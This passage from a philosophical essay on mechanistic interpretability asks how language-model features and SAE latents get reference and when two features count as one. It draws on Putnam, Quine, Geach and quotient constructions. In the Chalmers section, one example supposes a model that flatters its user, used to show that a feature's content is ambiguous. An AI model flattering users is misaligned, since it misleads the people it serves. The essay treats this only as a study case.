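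The ants' pattern doesn't mean anything. Luke's message is a false statement about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Yet the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so Luke's word can't get its reference from his beliefs. It refers to Peano because Luke learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still say something false if they call an elm a beech, because they use the words for whatever experts use them for.

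Language models also get their words from this community. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore take the relevant evidence to be the history of the words and whether a model belongs to the community that uses them. They don't claim to have settled this. A model might not qualify if membership requires drawing the usual inferences from a word, or intending to use it as others do. They don't expect inferences to be an obstacle, since connections between words are what a language model is best placed to learn.

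This would explain how "sea" in a model's output could refer to the sea, even though the model's internal relations don't determine what the word refers to. It doesn't directly apply to features, because nobody used latent A to talk about the sea and then passed it on to the model. At most, A could inherit its reference from the word if its role in the network were to process the word, and many latents don't correspond to any word.

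Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on other speakers for the causal part of their account. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can refer to it because they learned about it from others. They also add functions from training, so they would look at what a model's training rewarded. They think even a prompt can provide a temporary function. For example, if a prompt pairs colour words with numerical colour codes and asks for the next code, the right answer depends on the colours.

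They deliberately leave open whether such a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves in that case. One answer is that grounding would let us say when a feature is wrong. Latent A fires on a sentence about a singer in front of a sea of fans. This is an error if A's function is to indicate the sea, but not if its function is to indicate the word "sea".

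### From features to propositions

Even if we knew what every feature referred to, we might not know what a model was representing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that features for "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a model that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". We would also want to know whether the model treats a proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log" that lists the model's attitudes to propositions over time.

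Chalmers recommends two kinds of evidence for a state's content: information (what the state correlates with) and use (what it makes the system do). Researchers found both in a network trained on the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they changed the activations to indicate a different position, the network's moves suited the new position. The evidence is less clear for many SAE latents. A latent that fires when a model flatters its user might be a concept of flattery, or it might just be part of the model's tendency to flatter.

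Chalmers accepts that reference can depend on a system's surroundings, as it does on Twin Earth. Researchers could therefore include facts about the surroundings in their evidence, or restrict themselves to *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal states. For example, we might say that a feature represents "the clear liquid around here" rather than water. This description fits the networks from both planets and is probably enough to predict what they will write. But we still have to explain how anything in the network comes to be about clearness or liquids, and Putnam's argument applies to these as well.

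### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that reference involves a set of abilities rather than a single link between a word and a thing. Someone who refers to Paris, for example, can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, and accept a correction if they call it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls such a set a *referential profile*. Human practice leaves traces of these profiles in text, and training converts the traces into weights. On this account, models may have a derivative kind of reference, without the perception and memory that support reference in people.

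Rhee counts interventions on features as evidence. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the bridge began to appear in the model's responses in unrelated conversations. The bridge's name is split into several tokens, so Rhee takes the result to show that the model has combined them into something that behaves like a representation of one object.

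The experiment is good evidence that the model has organised much of what people write about the bridge around one direction, though Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the feature too. It is weaker evidence about reference, because amplifying the feature changes which tokens the model writes, and the model would write the same tokens if "Golden Gate Bridge" were the name of something else. The part of Rhee's claim about reference therefore has to rest on where the text came from, as it does for Mandelkern and Linzen.

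Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained language model. The two networks would have the same features, with the same effects. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, their states would also have the same meanings. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the accidental network's words would be like the ants' pattern, at least until it joined a community of speakers. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the accidental network's features would have no functions from training, so they couldn't misrepresent anything. Chalmers could say that the networks shared their narrow content but might differ in what they referred to. Rhee could say that only the trained network had inherited any referential profiles. Experiments on the networks couldn't decide between these answers, because both networks would always give the same results.

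## Indiscernibility arguments in a limited vocabulary

Researchers choose what to measure in a trained network and what to measure it on, because the network doesn't come with names, predicates and quantifiers for describing its features. Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object that people in mechanistic interpretability call features: single neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary and components of a circuit. A measurement that distinguishes two objects of one kind, such as the cosine between two directions, may not apply to objects of another kind.

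Ladyman and colleagues treat discernibility in a given vocabulary as a mathematical question and the adequacy of the vocabulary as a philosophical one. Once we have a table of measurements for a set of features, it is usually easy to work out which features are discernible, but harder to know whether the table leaves out something important. Button gives an example of a vocabulary that is inadequate for counting people because it has only words for eye colours. Anyone who held that things indiscernible in this vocabulary are identical would have to conclude that at most one person has brown eyes.

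### Concluding that there are two

If one latent fires on a sentence and another doesn't, they are two different latents. Further measurements can distinguish features that we couldn't tell apart before, but they can't merge features we have already distinguished, because the larger vocabulary still contains the condition that separated them.

However, the condition has to be about the features themselves. "Hesperus" has eight letters and "Phosphorus" has ten, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* notes, but both name Venus. Similarly, one latent can have the label "sea" in one directory and "ocean" in another.

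Time causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) describes two photographs of a dog who has a grey muzzle in only one of them. A popular solution treats having a grey muzzle as a relation to a time, so one dog can have it in old age and lack it as a puppy. Likewise, one feature may fire on 3 per cent of tokens halfway through training and on 5 per cent at the end. Different rates can show that there are two features only if we measured them at the same stage of training and on the same texts. A single feature could easily have rates of 5.0 and 5.3 per cent on two random samples of 10,000 tokens.

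With these precautions, we can safely infer that discernible things are distinct, whatever vocabulary we use. This conclusion applies only to the things we measured, so two distinct latents may still represent one feature.

### Merging what we can't tell apart

The inference from "indiscernible" to "one" depends entirely on the vocabulary. To see what it involves, we can build a *quotient structure*, in which each group of indiscernible things becomes a single object:

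1. We put two features in the same group if they aren't even weakly discernible.
2. We treat each group as one object.
3. We give each group the measurements that its members have.

Ketland proves that every sentence without the identity sign is true of the groups exactly when it is true of the original features. The table shows the construction for features A to D from earlier, which fire on 10, 2, 5 and 5 per cent of tokens.

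| Vocabulary | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a feature fires on more than 3 per cent of tokens | {A, C, D}, {B} | 2 |
| Firing rates | {A}, {B}, {C, D} | 3 |
| Firing rates and cosines | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 4 |

If the vocabulary describes only firing rates, C and D merge into one object because both fire on 5 per cent of tokens. "Some feature fires on 5 per cent of tokens" stays true after the merger. "Two different features fire on 5 per cent of tokens" becomes false, but we can't express the second sentence without the identity sign.

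Cosines separate C and D again, because C has a cosine of −0.4 with D, while D has a cosine of 1 with itself. No condition on a single feature separates them still, but if we merged them, the merged feature would have a cosine of −0.4 with itself, and the sentence "no feature has a cosine of −0.4 with itself" would change from true to false. So we can merge features safely only if they aren't even weakly discernible.

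The number of groups is the smallest number of features that fits the measurements, but larger numbers fit too. Ketland also reverses the construction by adding a new object that copies all the properties and relations of an old one. Suppose we add a feature that fires on 2 per cent of tokens, has a cosine of 1 with B, and has the same cosines as B with everything else. Every sentence without the identity sign keeps its truth value, so collecting more firing rates and cosines can't rule out such twins.

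This hardly matters for the latents of an SAE, since the software stores each one separately and we can count the storage locations. We have no similar way to count a network's own features, but measuring the average number active per token across the whole network might help. With four features, this average is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.22. If C and D were one feature, it would be 0.17. If we could measure the average directly, we would know that two features had a rate of 5 per cent, though we could not tell them apart by their rates.

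A very small vocabulary leaves many things indiscernible. With a single yes-or-no property, at least two of any three things are indiscernible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relative identity points out. With $n$ such properties there are at most $2^n$ groups, so separating the 16,384 latents of a typical SAE takes at least 14 properties. Relations can discern much more than properties can. The relation "has a cosine below 1 with" alone discerns every pair of latents whose directions differ.

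### Quine's advice

Quine recommended mergers of this kind in a 1950 essay, reprinted in *From a Logical Point of View*. His maxim is that objects we can't distinguish in a given discourse "should be construed as identical for that discourse". If everything we say about a person applies equally to everyone with the same income, Quine advises us to talk about income groups instead of people. This simplifies the subject without losing anything we wanted to say.

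We could apply this advice to features. Someone who only wants to know which firing rates occur in a network can treat C and D as one object, "the 5 per cent group", but someone who wants to remove D and leave C in place has to treat them as two.

In *From a Logical Point of View*, Quine describes a square figure that contains 33 outlined regions, including 16 triangles and 5 squares. If we ignore everything except shape, the 33 regions become 5 new objects, one for each shape. The shape "triangle" cannot be the total area that the triangles cover. The triangles together cover the whole figure, and so do the squares, so "triangle" and "square" would be the same object.

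We can make the same error with features if we replace a group of directions with the subspace they span. Two perpendicular directions span a plane, and if we rotate both by 45 degrees within that plane, the new pair still spans it. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of C's and D's directions has a cosine of only about 0.55 with each, so it would not count as a match for either. The merged object is a class of features, and it has a direction only if its members share one.

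Quine acknowledged that the maxim is relative to a discourse, and vague where the limits of the discourse are vague. It works best in a closed system such as propositional logic, where only the truth or falsity of each statement matters. Research on networks is not closed, since someone can always run a new test. Quine also pointed out that the maxim reduces the number of objects only within the discourse. The people still exist, and the income groups are additional objects. Merging C and D therefore simplifies our description without reducing the number of features in the network.

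### Relative identity

The philosopher Peter Geach drew the more radical conclusion that there is no absolute identity. "Has the same income as" behaves exactly like "is identical to" in a theory where people with equal incomes are indistinguishable, but not in a richer theory. Geach argued that we can never establish that a relation is more than indiscernibility in some vocabulary. In his view, things are only the same *something*, such as the same person, the same river or the same feature. Two things could then be the same in one respect and different in another.

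The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relative identity objects that Geach's argument assumes what it denies. To say that $a$ and $b$ are indiscernible in one vocabulary and discernible in another, we have to start with two things, and the new vocabulary only lets us notice a difference that was already there. This seems right for features, since C and D were already two before we measured their cosine. Geach also needs the identity of indiscernibles. Without it, being unable to distinguish two things in a vocabulary gives us no reason to call them identical, even relative to that vocabulary.

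Geach also objected to Quine. He argued that if we introduce income groups for one purpose, we might introduce groups of people with the same job or surname for others, and end up with a "Baroque Meinongian ontology", meaning far too many kinds of object. His best-known example is the "surman". A surman is a man, and two men are the same surman if they have the same surname. There would then be just one surman called Jones, and Geach asked which of the Joneses he is.

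According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on identity, the question has an answer once we decide how to reinterpret the smaller vocabulary. We can use the class of all the Joneses as the surman, or pick one Jones to represent the rest. In a table of firing rates, we could likewise list only C and let it represent D too. Nothing in the network would make C the right choice. When we return to a vocabulary that distinguishes C from D, we don't have to include the group containing them among our objects.

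Molto (2014), in *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, considers the arguments for Geach's theory inconclusive, but also rejects the arguments against it. We can describe features without settling this. When two opposed latents represent one quantity, we can say that there are two latents and one feature, which both latents represent. This description doesn't require relative identity, although people may call them "the same feature but different latents", which sounds like an example of it. We can treat "the same feature" in two networks like a word printed twice. If a page contains two copies of the word "sea", we can count two copies and one word without a special theory of identity. We do need a rule for which copies belong to the same word, and for features the rule is whichever standard of matching we chose.

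### Arguments that no fact settles reference

Suppose we know one of C and D stands for the sea and the other for deserts, but not which is which. We can't decide from firing rates and cosines alone, because swapping C and D leaves every entry in the table unchanged. One might conclude there is no fact about which feature stands for the sea.

That doesn't follow, because the automorphism is only guaranteed to preserve the measurements made so far. The tie shows that those measurements aren't enough to choose between the interpretations, but one more could break it. For example, C often fires on the token right after D fires, while D rarely fires right after C. If the texts often mention the sea right after a desert but rarely a desert right after the sea, this favours the interpretation on which C stands for the sea.

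If a symmetry held under every possible measurement, there might be nothing more to find out. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (Caulton and Butterfield, 2010) describes a view on which an object is an individual only through its qualities and its relations to other things. Swapping two objects that have the same role then gives a new mathematical model but not a new state of affairs, and the apparent difference comes from redundant labels. If C and D were symmetric in every respect, two tables that listed them in opposite orders would describe the same network. But we could only conclude this if we knew that our vocabulary was complete, and a vocabulary of rates and cosines clearly isn't.

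Putnam's argument is different because it reinterprets the predicates along with the names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an example with three sentences: the sprinters Bolt and Powell are Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. These sentences are also true if the names refer to 3, 5 and 4 respectively and "is Jamaican" means "is odd". If we add that Bolt is faster than Powell, and Powell faster than Gatlin, we can still interpret the names as numbers by letting "is faster than" hold from 3 to 5, from 5 to 4 and from 3 to 4. We can reinterpret any further sentence about the sprinters in the same way.

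Putnam's argument therefore does not depend on a limited vocabulary. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, states the underlying theorem for any theory with a non-trivial model, however rich its language. Adding measurements can even increase the number of reinterpretations. We can permute our four features in 24 ways, reinterpreting the table's predicates to match. Swapping C and D leaves each predicate true of the same features, so the permutations come in equivalent pairs and give only 12 different interpretations. Adding the order of firing defeats the automorphism argument, because swapping C and D then changes what "often fires just after" applies to. But since no permutation that moves a feature now leaves every predicate unchanged, Putnam can offer 24 different interpretations, twice as many as before.

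The structuralist's reply doesn't work against Putnam either. The Sun and the Moon have different roles in the world, so there is a real difference between "Sol" referring to the Sun and "Sol" referring to the Moon, even if the same sentences are true in both cases.

To resist Putnam's argument, we need a constraint on reference that isn't just another sentence that can be reinterpreted. One candidate is the history of a word, which Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, but measurements inside the network don't include that history. Another is causation, but Button points out that it can't help with things that have no causes or effects. If numbers have none, causal connections to the numbers themselves can't determine whether a feature stands for seven or eight.

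Button also discusses the philosopher Vann McGee's constraint that some names must refer to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. A similar rule for features would require C to stand for the same thing on every input, so we could no longer choose a new permutation for each input. Choosing one permutation for all inputs might also fail, because it could swap something that exists in every situation with something that exists in only a few. But we could still swap two things that exist in every situation, such as the Sun and the Moon.

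### Features that are neither names nor sentences

Putnam's argument is about languages, in which names and predicates combine to form sentences that are true or false. It isn't obvious that features do anything similar. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* also notes that the argument assumes the context principle, on which names are assigned references only to account for the truth or falsity of sentences. Researchers who assign a reference to a feature usually also want other things, such as a way to tell when the feature has fired by mistake.

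Suppose a network with a camera has a feature that fires at the beach and stays off in the desert. We can treat each firing as a report with only one part, like a shout of "Sea!" The feature is right in both places if it stands for the sea, but wrong in both if we reassign it to deserts. In Putnam's example, we could change what "Sol" refers to because we also changed what "glows" is true of. A single feature has no second part that we can adjust to compensate.

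Button considers a theory of truth on which a true sentence doesn't need names that pick out things, just some fact that makes it true. Permutation is even easier on this theory, because we can reassign the facts to the sentences in any way we like. An obvious objection is that a fact should guarantee the truth of the sentence it is assigned to. The camera example shows that this objection is strong for features, because we can observe the same feature on many occasions, and a reassignment that suits one firing will usually fail on another.

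We can supply the missing second part in two ways. First, in a network that reads only text, we can reinterpret the tokens together with the features, so that both the word "sea" and the feature that fires on it are about deserts. Second, some networks combine features in a way that resembles a sentence. The earlier exchange of Paris and Oslo worked because we could also reinterpret the vector that links countries to their capitals. In such cases, Putnam's argument applies much as it does to language.

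Even a feature with a single part may have no definite reference, though the rival interpretations will be less strange. Phillips (2017) argues in *Inscrutability and visual objects* that there is no fact about whether states of the visual system represent whole three-dimensional bodies or only the surfaces that face the viewer. Phillips thinks this holds even if Quine was wrong about language. A body and its facing surface appear together, much like Quine's rabbits and their attached parts, so a state that responds to one also responds to the other. There could likewise be no fact about whether a feature represents the sea or salt water. We could separate those two by showing the network a tank of salt water, if its training gave it any way to respond to one. No such test separates a body from its facing surface, since we can't show a camera a body without also showing it a surface.

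### Matches that don't add up

The quotient construction needs an equivalence relation, so if $a$ is related to $b$ and $b$ is related to $c$, then $a$ must be related to $c$. Indiscernibility in a vocabulary meets this condition, but matching by a threshold does not.

If three directions in a plane lie at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, neighbours have a cosine of 0.77 and match at the usual threshold of 0.7, but the outer two have a cosine of 0.17 and don't match. If we group everything that a chain of matches connects, we get one feature. If we require every member of a group to match every other member, we get two, and the middle direction could go with either neighbour. Longer chains give worse results. Five steps of 36 degrees, each with a cosine of 0.81, lead from a direction to its exact opposite.

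Matching therefore isn't a kind of indiscernibility. Even if "matches" were the only relation in our vocabulary, we could tell the directions at 0 and 40 degrees apart, because only the one at 40 matches the direction at 80 degrees. The quotient construction would leave all three directions separate.

The ship of Theseus illustrates this problem. Replacing one plank seems to leave the same ship, but after enough replacements, all the planks may come from another ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relative identity suggests comparing each stage with a fixed original instead of the stage before it. Two stages are the same *relative to* the original if each differs from it only slightly.

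We can do this with features by choosing a reference direction and grouping whatever matches it, but the result depends on the choice. If we use the direction at 40 degrees, all three directions belong together, but if we use the one at 0 degrees, the one at 80 is left out. With a strict enough threshold, all the members of a group would match each other, though fewer latents would pass. If every member has a cosine of at least 0.93 with the reference, each lies within 22 degrees of the reference, so any two members lie within 44 degrees of each other and have a cosine above 0.7.

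### Too many properties

A small vocabulary merges things that are different, but allowing every property makes discernibility trivial, just as counting "being identical with $a$" as a property does. The set $\{a\}$ separates $a$ from everything else, as Ketland notes, so if membership in any set counts as a property, every pair is discernible.

Two latents from separate training runs will almost never have the same cosines to eight decimal places, so with exact measurements almost no feature would count as recurring. If we compare two random samples of one latent's activations on 1,000 properties, testing each at the 5 per cent significance level, we should expect about 50 false differences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the risk of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity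 of the set we search. Unrestricted alignment maps cause false matches rather than false differences, since they make almost any network seem to match any algorithm.

We can exclude some properties from the vocabulary on principle, such as a latent's index and the sign of its first coordinate in the residual stream, because they can change when the network's computation doesn't. We should also round measurements coarsely enough that repeating the experiment gives the same values. Deciding what the vocabulary must include is harder.

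*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes a common requirement that a method for converting activation vectors into concepts be injective, meaning that it never gives two different vectors the same description. Researchers can then translate any change in the concepts into a definite change in the activations. If we record only colour in the earlier example with blue and red cubes and eggs, a blue cube and a blue egg get the same description, so "make it red" doesn't determine which activation vector to produce. Recording both colour $c$ and shape $s$, each of which is 1 or −1, removes the ambiguity.

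But it also disappears if we record $c + s$ and $c - s$. These two numbers determine colour and shape, so this vocabulary distinguishes exactly the same activation vectors. The paper therefore also calls for guarantees of uniqueness, and notes that many current methods don't reliably find one standard set of features. Any such guarantee needs further assumptions, and different reasonable assumptions can lead to different features. If the four kinds of object are equally common, colour and shape are statistically independent, while $c + s$ and $c - s$ are not, so a method that favours independent features would choose colour and shape. But either $c + s$ or $c - s$ is zero for every picture, while $c$ and $s$ are never zero, so a method that favours sparse features would choose the sum and the difference.
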